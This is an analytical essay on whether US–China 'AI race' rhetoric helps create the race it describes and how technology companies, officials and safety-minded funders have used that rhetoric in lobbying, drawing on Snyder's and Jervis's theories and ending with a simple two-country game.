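# US–China AI race rhetoric: whether it creates the race it describes, and how industry uses it in lobbying

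## The two charges against talk of an AI race

American politicians, executives and commentators often describe the development of artificial intelligence as a race between the United States and China. In the usual race narrative, the two countries are competing for supremacy in AI and the loser will suffer greatly. Both main US parties use it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal paper, quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell, who both spoke of the need or the wish to beat China at a Senate hearing in May 2025. In September 2026, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, Associated Press,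 2026).

In a longer version of the race idea, promoters also suggest that the world must choose between American AI with democratic values and Chinese AI controlled by the Communist Party, according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*.

Critics say that talk of an AI race helps produce the race it describes, and that it serves the people who repeat it, above all AI companies that want public money, lighter regulation and an end to state AI laws. Hawks, meaning here people who think the United States must stay ahead of China in AI and should plan for rivalry, reply that the competition exists whatever Americans say about it. Much of the dispute depends on what the two countries are competing for, and "race" can refer to at least four different goals.

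### Four things that "race" can mean

**Reaching AGI first.** Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Reaching it first matters most if it brings a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The phrase comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, reports that Silicon Valley's views on AI made more sense to him once he had learned the phrase. The reasoning is roughly that AI that is good at AI research speeds up its own improvement, so a lead of months grows until nobody can close it, and the leader then uses it, for instance to cripple a rival's military command systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall,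 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

Doubters concentrate on the middle of that chain. Wang expects Chinese labs to follow closely behind any American breakthrough, much as the United States failed to keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. One contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations asks how a lead of perhaps six months would put the winner in a categorically different position. The opening step has become harder to dismiss. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, sees this work from the inside. He wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, driven mainly by its growing ability to build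 the next generation of AI.

The contest for military advantage is over how well armed forces and intelligence agencies use existing AI, and it requires neither AGI nor an end point. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races between the two countries. They separate this one from the race to AGI because a country can have the best model and still be slow to use it. They think the United States has a narrow lead in the race to AGI but a much less secure position in the others. Slow procurement holds back the Pentagon, while China's policy of fusing civilian and military technology gives it a structural advantage.

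**Share of the world market.** David Sacks, as White House adviser on AI, said America is winning if 80 percent of the world uses American technology and losing if 80 percent uses Chinese technology, a test that Kahl and Mitre quote. This contest is over diffusion, the worldwide spread of AI products, chips and standards. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* likens this kind of economic victory to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. In a race for market share, a country can be 60 percent ahead, fall back and recover, which would make no sense in a race to world domination.

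**Control of chips.** Training and running AI takes computing power, and Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, many of them designed by American firms such as Nvidia. In October 2022, Washington imposed sweeping export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them to the idea that American companies should pursue AGI while the government slowed China down. Chips are a means to the other three goals, but the goals lead to conflicting policies on selling them to China. Someone who fears a Chinese AGI will want to deny China the chips, while someone who cares about market share may want to sell them, reasoning that a Chinese developer who depends on American hardware has less reason to help build a domestic rival.

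A speaker can move between these meanings without noticing. Suppose a senator opposes a state law that would require safety tests for powerful models. The senator argues that China could dominate the world if it gets to AGI first, that Chinese models are already winning customers in Southeast Asia, and that the United States therefore cannot accept the delay. This supports a warning about the AGI race with evidence from the market, but lost customers are a commercial problem and weak evidence about who will reach AGI. If AGI really could confer domination, the case for testing it would also be stronger.

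*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticizes the inconsistency of people who dismiss worries about controlling AI because it is just another technology, then refuse any delay because there is a race to win. The essay notes that nobody won the electricity race or the car race in a way that changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has both. Nuclear weapons were different because a state either had them or did not. This argument goes a little too far. A technology can be much less decisive than the atomic bomb and still shift military and industrial strength over a decade or two, which is all that many hawks claim. But that kind of contest allows for a few months of testing, and "whoever wins AI wins" describes it poorly.

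### The causal charge and the interest charge

The causal charge is that the race narrative is a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false or unsettled at first but becomes true because it changes how people act. In a bank run, the standard example, depositors who fear that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. Between states, this usually happens through a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and they urge the United States not to provoke it into doing so. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) had already distinguished the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race, citing a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

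Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, describe a loop that can continue even if Beijing reacts little. People use claims about a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, then cite these as proof of the race. Their example is the H800, a reduced-specification chip that Nvidia built to sell in China under the export controls. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model on H800s, and US officials took its success as a reason for more controls. The loop helps explain why belief in a race lasts in Washington, but other evidence is needed to show that the loop changes what China does.

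The mild form of the interest charge is only that the race narrative is useful to those who spread it. The harsher form is that they engage in threat inflation, which means presenting a foreign danger as greater than the evidence supports. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026) makes the harsher charge in its title. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by a co-author of a study of the industry's rhetoric, is more careful. It says some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns, while others want government contracts, looser regulation and investment returns. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) combines the two charges. It calls the narrative largely a fiction, useful for policies that favour AI companies, and says the real race to AGI is among companies that are mostly American.

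People tend to conflate the two charges, as if showing that a company profits from the narrative also showed that the narrative is false. Whether a claim is true, whether the speaker believes it and whether the speaker gains from it are separate questions. Depositors in a bank run sincerely believe the bank will fail, and they cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. A roofer who warns that a roof will leak may be right, even though the roofer would earn money from the repair.

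The truth of race claims does not settle policy either. In September 2026, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace of AI development, and Trump dismissed such warnings the next day. Both men start from the danger of falling behind. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger. Amodei infers that democracies can slow down by as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows, while Trump infers that they should keep going. Their shared premise is not enough to show which of them is right, because that also depends on how big the lead is, how much a given rule would cost and how dangerous the technology is.

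The interest charge also applies to more people than usually face it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company was winning the commercial contest when he proposed to slow it, and presses the point even assuming Amodei's concern is genuine. Trump's allies described calls for a slowdown as overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Beijing has an interest too, and Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reported in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that Chinese experts were making much the same case as the American critics. Transformer discloses that its main funder also backed think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's approach to China. Interests are so common in this debate that rejecting every claim made by someone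 who has one would leave very few.

The causal charge depends on whether Chinese budgets, plans or control of compute changed after American race talk, whether Chinese officials gave that talk as a reason, and whether they would have done the same anyway. The effect of the talk is hard to separate from that of export controls, which arrived at the same time and gave Beijing a much stronger grievance. If the talk has already created a race, then the race is now real, and it no longer helps critics to call it a fiction.

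Lobbying records, campaign money and what companies ask for when they mention China are useful evidence for the interest charge. Consistency is a better test of a company's sincerity than profit. If a company cites the race to oppose a safety law but ignores it when it wants to sell chips to China, there is reason to doubt that it is sincere. Private statements are also evidence. According to Transformer, Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Joe Biden's senior officials had come back to China. Officials who are blunter about a threat in private than in public are probably sincere, though they can still be wrong.

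### Who holds which position

Some hawks also support regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, a hawk himself, insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he wants to maintain export controls. The same essay proposes coordination with China on safety and federal legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Kahl and Mitre combine strict export controls with narrow cooperation, starting with sharing information about AI accidents. Of the five races they list, the one they say both countries should avoid is a "race to the bottom" on safety.

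Drexel (2026), another hawk, thinks Washington is right to talk about military and economic advantage, but *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* also emphasizes a moral contest over the character of the technology itself.

Some deregulators want neither strict safety rules nor strict export controls. Sacks welcomed the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI and argued that it was better to have Chinese systems run on American chips than to push China to make its own. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Their position is consistent if AGI is not imminent, because the competition is then for the world market, and both domestic rules and export bans hinder sales. It is much weaker if AGI is close. Trump has acknowledged a need for some regulation, without saying what it should contain, and has suggested that winning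 would itself help with the risks.

Cooperation advocates hold that the United States and China should limit AI risks together and that race talk hinders this. Few of them deny that the two countries compete. Bauschard, a sharp critic of the race narrative, grants that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He complains that the narrative's proponents do not define "lead". One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other uses AI in more factories and hospitals, and topping a leaderboard does not give a country the capacity to build drones. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve safety on its own and jointly with China.

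While still competing, the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

### How state and federal law fit together

Much of the lobbying that invokes the race has concerned American states, because the Constitution leaves them a general power to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of their residents without federal permission. Where Congress has passed no law on a subject, each of the fifty states may write its own. A big state can in practice set terms for the whole country, since a company may find it easier to follow California's rules everywhere than to build a separate product for California.

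Congress can stop this through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so a state law gives way if Congress says it must. Courts can also infer preemption, for instance when it is impossible to obey both laws. A president has much less power here. An executive order can direct government lawyers to sue a state, or agencies to use any discretion they have over grants, but it ordinarily cannot cancel a state law by itself.

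Preemption can remove state laws without replacing them. The federal minimum wage is a floor that states may exceed, but when Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also barred states from regulating fares, so no government set them. AI companies and their opponents have fought over which of these models to follow, most openly in 2025 over a proposed moratorium that would have barred enforcement of state AI laws for several years. Transformer reports that the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and give China a chance to surge ahead. A federal safety standard that replaced the state laws would address the complaint about a patchwork. But by Garekar's account, Congress was still divided and inactive on AI regulation in September 2026. Preemption without such a standard would leave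 developers mainly under general law, such as the rules on fraud and defective products.

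## Who made the race with China a theme in Washington

American technology executives had been telling Congress since at least 2018 that domestic rules would help their Chinese competitors. By 2025, this argument had become a complaint that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. Pentagon advisers, a former head of Google and people worried about AI safety gave Washington other reasons to think in terms of a race.

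The main history of the industry's part is *When the Chips are Down* (2026), an unpublished paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, which supplied much of the material for Transformer's article. It traces how technology companies used the narrative to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Its evidence is mostly documentary: testimony, advertisements, essays, submissions to government, and the careers and investments of the people who wrote them. Such evidence is good for establishing who said what and when, but weaker for establishing how much the talk mattered, because a search for uses of an argument will miss officials who ignored it or who reached the same view by reading Chinese military journals.

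### China's 2017 plan and its American readers

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. Some Americans saw it as the start of a new period of technological competition, according to *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020). In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as important as the space race. Others spoke of a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

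Lis Siegel, a doctoral researcher at Oxford who studies the origins of the race narrative, thinks that many of these readers misunderstood the plan. In an interview with the podcast Computer Says Maybe, she describes it as a grand shopping list with little substance on implementation. Beijing leaves much of that to ministries and regional governments, which compete with each other for central funding more than with the United States. Translation added to the confusion. Chinese has no articles, so a phrase that Americans read as "the" leading AI power could also have meant "a" leading one. Some readers also took a term in a passage on basic research to mean AGI, when it probably meant general-purpose models. Siegel does not claim to settle whether the plan meant "the" or "a" leading power, and even the second is a large and openly stated ambition.

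The plan also came out as a trade war was starting, and the US named China as a strategic competitor in its 2017 National Security Strategy. Washington would probably have paid attention to Chinese AI in those years whatever Silicon Valley said.

In the same year Sam Altman of OpenAI, then a small research lab, reportedly began telling American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. When officials pressed him for a source, he said only that he had heard things, according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. One official looked into the claim and concluded that it was a sales pitch. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme.

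These accounts all come from one New Yorker article, written years after the first meetings. If the article is right, this episode comes closer than any other in this history to a knowing exaggeration, though Altman may have heard a garbled version of the State Council's plan, which others were also misreading at the time. The government also checked the company's story about China and found nothing to support it.

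### The argument against antitrust and privacy law

Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in April 2018, after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, its companies would fall behind Chinese competitors working under different rules. A photographer caught his notes, which included a reply to any proposal to break up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Two years earlier, as Transformer points out, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square in an effort to court the Chinese government. Many Americans changed their minds about China in those two years, but the notes show that he had prepared to use the China argument on antitrust as well as on privacy.

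Other companies and their lobbyists took it up, as the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, described in 2023. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, Zuckerberg's deputy, said that while people worried about the size of American companies, nobody was going to break up the Chinese ones. In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a white paper that presented a group of antitrust bills as a danger to national security. The association objected, for instance, that limits on mergers would bind American companies but not foreign rivals, and that a duty to share data with competitors could put the data in foreign hands. Twelve former security officials signed a similarly worded letter. Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology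 companies. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a federal privacy bill, arguing that the country was in a global race with China to lead in AI. The 2021–22 Congress passed none of these bills, though many domestic opponents had reasons unrelated to China.

The lobbyists' warning that only American companies faced this kind of scrutiny was factually weak, because Beijing was fining Alibaba and Tencent under its own competition rules and writing new data protection laws at the time. Not everyone in Washington accepted the lobbyists' reasoning, either. In his July 2021 executive order on competition, President Biden argued that the way to meet foreign monopolies was to have more competition at home.

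The race with China is clearly a convenient argument for the companies concerned, since it can be used against consent rules for facial recognition, merger limits, data sharing and a general privacy law. Still, each use of the argument has to be judged separately, because a badly drafted duty to share data could create a security hole even if the same lobbyists were wrong about mergers. *Regulate or Compete?*, an essay on the China factor in American AI policy, also traces the argument's spread from privacy and antitrust to AI. It concludes that the American lead was big enough to leave room for safety rules.

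### Eric Schmidt and the National Security Commission

Eric Schmidt, who had run Google for a decade, once doubted that China had a bright future in technology, according to Siegel. The 2017 plan seems to have changed his mind. That November, while chairman of Google's parent company, he told a national security conference that the American lead would last about five more years, after which China would catch up "extremely quickly". He cited the plan as evidence, according to TechYes' *Eric Schmidt says America needs to ‘get its act together’* (2017).

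Schmidt already advised the Pentagon as a member of its Defense Innovation Board. Siegel reports that Schmidt suggested a national commission on AI, and that Defense Secretary Jim Mattis wrote a letter in support. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Schmidt became its chairman.

In their 2021 final report, the commissioners warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared and that China's progress should concern all Americans. They asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, less than half of what the commissioners wanted. When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt founded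 the Special Competitive Studies Project with private money, the same senior staff and much the same aims. The AI Now Institute sees this succession as a sign that talk of a race with China, once sporadic, had become institutionalized.

Siegel attributes Schmidt's influence to his combination of technical credibility, a fortune and an advisory role inside government, which let him promote the same idea in a company boardroom and a congressional hearing and sound like an insider in both. It helped that few people in Washington could judge AI independently and that few of those knew China well. Siegel compared narratives about AI over 10 to 12 years to see which ones captured the state's attention, and some failed. Elon Musk told the National Governors Association in 2017 that superintelligence might kill everyone, and the idea gained ground in government when prominent people pushed it. In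 her view, it began to fade around the time ChatGPT turned the technology into a consumer product, perhaps because companies did not want frightened customers.

Siegel indicates that this last explanation is partly a guess. The rise of the idea is better documented than the reasons for its decline, and concern about AI catastrophe has since returned to the centre of politics. She says that the race narrative did not depend on one or two people, but that Schmidt's part is notable because ideas tended to advance once someone like him took them up. The record of his meetings and appointments supports that much, but it cannot show what Congress would have done without him.

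Schmidt's own views were more mixed than his role suggests. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he argued that the United States should preserve its advantages, but also that rivals should explore limits on AI capabilities and that the two countries should keep collaborating where their interests overlap. In November 2024, he told an audience at Harvard that the United States was falling behind China, which The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported as a shift from his earlier position.

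### How common the language was

Arms-race language was already widespread when the commission began its work. Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding counted more than 50,000 Google results for "AI arms race" in late 2018, up from fewer than 300 before 2016. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) traces the phrase "AI cold war" to a Wired article of October 2018.

Counts like these rise for any subject that is becoming popular, as AI was. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University tried to correct for this in a study published in 2020. Its researchers searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for language that presented AI as a competition. They also recorded whether the language was meant to explain the state of the world, motivate a change in it, or criticise the framing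 itself. The number of articles with competition language kept growing, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan.

The early peak is hard to reconcile with any history in which the 2017 plan or Schmidt's speeches started everything. But the researchers counted every kind of rivalry, including battles between companies for talented staff, so the peak is weak evidence of fear of China in particular. They also used only three English-language outlets and called their findings provisional. Their finding about motives is more useful here. Most of the competition language was explanatory, but the Americans who most often used it to call for change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. This fits the documentary histories and shows that elected politicians and soldiers were using such language for their own purposes well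 before ChatGPT.

### The safety community and the race to AGI

The CSET researchers warned that perceptions of an arms race could lead great powers to neglect safety. Yet several people from the same centre soon worked on the export controls of October 2022, the strongest measure Washington had taken against Chinese AI. WIRED, as quoted by Transformer, attributed the main work on the controls to a few people whose careers overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at Schmidt's commission, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers.

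In 2021 and 2022, officials worried about the misuse of advanced AI in general. According to The Cairo Review, this worry narrowed to China, as an authoritarian state that might misuse the technology and reach AGI first. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some of Biden's senior officials came to believe that AGI was near, might arrive suddenly, and would bring a decisive strategic advantage. On those assumptions, denying China chips looks like a safety policy. Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner both published versions of this argument in 2024.

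Some of the money behind these ideas came from people who said they wanted to prevent catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, helped fund CSET and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the government. It also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation was not neutral, because it had given OpenAI a $30 million grant and had close links with Anthropic, and American labs may gain when their Chinese rivals lack chips. But the theory that companies were trying to escape regulation does not easily explain the involvement of a charity that pays for research on global catastrophes.

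Part of the AI safety movement helped make the case for containing China, which is awkward for critics who want the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Its motive was the same fear of AGI that leads others in the movement to want a joint agreement. The two groups disagree about whether a US lead would leave more or less time for caution.

### The same race under Trump, with a different finish line

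Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks said the model showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had hobbled American companies without regard for whether China would do the same. The day after Trump took office, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI supplied data and software to the Pentagon, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling him that America must win "the AI War". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that Vice President JD Vance, speaking in Paris in February, warned European governments against partnering with authoritarian regimes on AI.

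Advisers who doubted that AGI was close now defined victory as market share. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the new priority as exporting the "American AI technology stack", meaning chips, data storage and the models that run on them. It links the change to the interests of American technology companies, which had made as much profit as they could from hardware controls and were looking for more abroad. It also points to signs that the controls had spurred Chinese innovation. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, made diffusion central.

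The advisers had changed too. Biden's came largely from think tanks and the national security commission. Among Trump's senior technology officials, Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, had compared AGI with the atomic bomb in 2024 and worried about how American labs protected their secrets, according to Fortune (2024). The race narrative could justify first a tight blockade and then an export drive, so it evidently did not determine policy by itself, but it gave whoever was in office a reason for urgency. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

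### Snyder's theory of threat inflation

Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in rivalry exaggerated foreign threats. They take the comparison from *Myths of Empire*, a 1991 book by the political scientist Jack Snyder about why great powers so often harm themselves through aggressive policies. Snyder's cases are Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States.

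In Snyder's account, some industries and parts of the state gain a great deal from expansion or military preparation, while the burden falls on everyone. Few of these groups can get their way alone, so they trade support, a practice known as logrolling. For example, the army backs the navy's request for ships in return for the navy's support for its offensive plan. The groups then defend the whole package as necessary for national survival. Politicians who hold the coalition together repeat this argument, and eventually the public, and often the original promoters, come to believe it.

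*Imperial Temptations* (Snyder 2003), an essay against the Bush administration's doctrine of preventive war, gives examples of how such groups kept control of the debate. The directors of the steelmaker Krupp subsidised the German Navy League before 1914. The German army and navy kept secret the documents that showed the flaws in their own war plans. When experts on a civilian planning board in Japan pointed out contradictions in the militarists' reasoning, the government fired them. Kaiser Wilhelm's ministers knew they were manipulating opinion, but the generation that grew up hearing their slogans believed them.

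Parts of this theory fit the AI race quite well. A race benefits relatively few companies and agencies, and their demands do look like a package: research money for the labs, contracts for defence firms, chip controls for security officials and lighter regulation for nearly everyone in the industry. By 2025 many people in Washington also took the race for granted though they had no stake in it, as the theory predicts for a second generation.

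The part about privileged information fits AI companies less well than it fits a general staff that hides its war plans. AI companies know things about their own models that officials cannot easily check, which gives them an advantage in any argument over how close AGI is. They have no such advantage on what Beijing intends. American intelligence agencies know far more about that than a software executive does, and when they looked for Altman's Chinese Manhattan Project, they did not find it. Washington seems to have had too few people who understood both China and AI, which let confident outsiders fill the gap.

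The American political system is also more open than those that worry Snyder most. As Duck of Minerva's *China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire" (1)* explains, his theory depends on "cartelization", in which a few concentrated interests, typically heavy industry and the military, capture the state. The AI industry is concentrated, but its companies disagree. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, Anthropic wants to stop those sales, and each has found an administration more sympathetic to its position. Snyder himself counts Britain and the United States among the powers that learned to pull back from overreach. Open politics is only a partial protection, though. He and Heeks recall that during the Cold War, American officials based policy on a nonexistent "bomber gap" and then an equally nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

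Those gaps are a better precedent for AI than imperial Germany, but they also show a limit of Snyder's theory. The missile gap was false, yet the Soviet Union really was a nuclear-armed rival. The theory can explain how an exaggerated threat survives in politics, but judging whether this one is exaggerated requires evidence about China. In an essay on threat inflation, the Cato Institute distinguishes dishonesty from misperception and notes that most academic work on misjudged dangers is about misperception. States can also underestimate threats, as they did with Nazi Germany. Among the 62 publications that He and Heeks reviewed, some critics of the "AI cold war" likewise attribute the rhetoric partly to sincere belief. The review began with a search for that phrase, so it covers a debate among people who write about the term and cannot show what most officials thought.

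### The critics' own funders

The people who wrote this history also have interests, so their claims need the same scrutiny they give Schmidt's and Altman's. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which is edited by Hashim, who co-wrote *When the Chips are Down*. Open Philanthropy also funds the centre where the article's writer is a resident journalist. The AI Now Institute wants stronger antitrust enforcement and privacy law, so it has a reason to discredit an argument that hinders both.

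Most of those claims can be confirmed, because they concern speeches, appointments and grants that anyone can look up. Transformer listed Open Philanthropy among those who appear to have shaped Biden's policy, despite the funding. The judgement that the race was largely invented in the United States is harder to verify from American sources, because it depends on what Chinese officials and companies were doing in the same years.

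## How talk of a race could produce one

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay. One of his examples was American trade unionists who excluded Black workers from their unions because they saw them as strikebreakers. Many of the excluded workers then had little choice but to take jobs during strikes, which the unionists cited as proof that they were right. This example is closer to the AI race than a bank run is, because the believers hold a false belief about another group's character and push that group into fitting it.

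Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to be false at first. If China was racing to AGI before anyone in Washington said so, American talk only described the race. If Chinese leaders were still undecided, the talk may have persuaded them to race. People who say the rhetoric caused the race usually mean this second case, which fits Merton's definition more loosely.

### From Washington to Beijing and back

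American talk can start a race only if several things happen in sequence. An official or executive announces that the United States must beat China to AGI. Chinese officials take this as evidence of American plans rather than as salesmanship, and conclude that the US government is more hostile, or more serious about AGI, than they had thought. They then change policy, perhaps by directing money, chips and researchers into a national AGI programme. American officials notice the programme, take it as confirmation that China is racing, and speed up their own work, which gives Chinese officials new reason to worry.

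*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes most of this sequence. AI companies aim their warnings at American regulators and security officials, Werner writes, but the warnings also reach China. If Chinese leaders believe the companies' claim that whoever falls behind will live permanently under someone else's values, they have two logical responses. They can try to catch up or, if they think they can't, try to stop everyone's progress by disrupting the production of advanced chips. Taiwan makes many of those chips, so Werner fears that race talk could lead to a military crisis there as well as a faster race.

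Werner herself thinks AI is too powerful to let a rival take the lead. She grants that loud warnings would be reasonable if Beijing were fully committed to the race while Washington lagged behind. She objects to them because in 2024 she saw the reverse, with China about a year behind on public tests.

Even if race rhetoric changes what leaders believe, it may not change policy. A Chinese leader could come to fear an American AGI and still decide that factories and hospitals are a better use of scarce chips, or could want a crash programme but lack the hardware for it.

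### Spirals and failures of deterrence

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two models of how states come into conflict. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe, but each arms out of fear and sees the other's arms as a sign of aggression. Both end up in more danger, as many historians think happened before 1914. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand. It tests its opponents and treats their concessions as weakness, as Hitler did in the 1930s. The remedies are opposite, because reassurance calms a frightened state but encourages an aggressive one, while threats restrain an aggressive state but make a frightened one arm faster.

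Jervis also explained how governments enter a spiral without noticing. Leaders know they mean no harm and assume the other side knows it too. When the other side arms anyway, they conclude that it has hostile aims. An American official who thinks of chip controls as purely defensive will therefore tend to see a Chinese chip programme as evidence of ambition rather than fear.

In a 1978 article, Jervis added that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. The second condition applies to AI, because a data centre that trains a model to find flaws in a country's own software can also train it to attack another country's. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that race talk makes this worse by encouraging policymakers to interpret even precautions as offensive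 moves. Xiao also warns of a danger specific to AI, that a government might mistake another country's malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack and have very little time to discover the error.

The claim that talk of a race can produce one assumes a spiral, in which each side sees the other as a threat and responds by competing harder. Hawks who think China would pursue supremacy whatever Americans said are closer to the deterrence model, in which conciliatory language is more dangerous than confrontational language.

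### How hardliners on each side help one another

Each government contains people who want to move faster and people who want more caution, a division that Jervis's models mostly leave out. A foreign speech can strengthen one group against the other without changing anyone's opinion of the foreign country. Suppose a Chinese ministry wants money for a huge data centre and a finance official would rather spend it elsewhere. The ministry can cite an American president's promise to dominate AI. If the ministry wins, Americans who want a crash programme of their own can cite the new data centre to Congress.

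Advocates of restraint lose ground for a related reason. Xiao writes that when people describe the relationship in adversarial terms, a politician can hardly propose cooperation without appearing to concede an advantage. Xiao therefore suggests modest steps: technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises on AI failures, and a channel for discussing incidents of uncertain cause. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes how race talk limits what regulators attempt at home and reduces international initiatives to non-binding statements of principle.

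*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), a Cambridge University anthology, raises similar concerns. Its contributors include the war historian Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think the arms race framing is powerful more because it can make itself true by narrowing political choices than because it is accurate.

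This domestic channel is easy to observe in the United States, where senators and lobbyists make the argument in public, but it is mostly hidden in China. Xiao's essay shows how one Chinese scholar who favours cooperation understands American talk of a race, but not how the leadership understands it.

### A two-player example

A simple game shows when beliefs about a rival matter. Two countries each choose whether to restrain their AI development or to race. If both restrain it, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 1, because both spend heavily and take risks without gaining an edge. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint because the country that races also faces the danger of an accident.

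Suppose one country estimates that the other will show restraint with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), which is 1 + 2*p*. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than 1 + 2*p*, that is, when *p* is above 50 percent.

| Belief that the rival will restrain | Value of restraint | Value of racing, if racing alone pays 3 | Value of racing, if racing alone pays 5 |
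|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 40 percent | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Rhetoric that lowers the belief from 70 to 40 percent reverses the choice, even though neither the technology nor the rival's plans have changed. Once one country races, the rival's best reply is to race too, because racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. Both end up with 1 instead of 4, and the outcome appears to confirm the prediction of a race.

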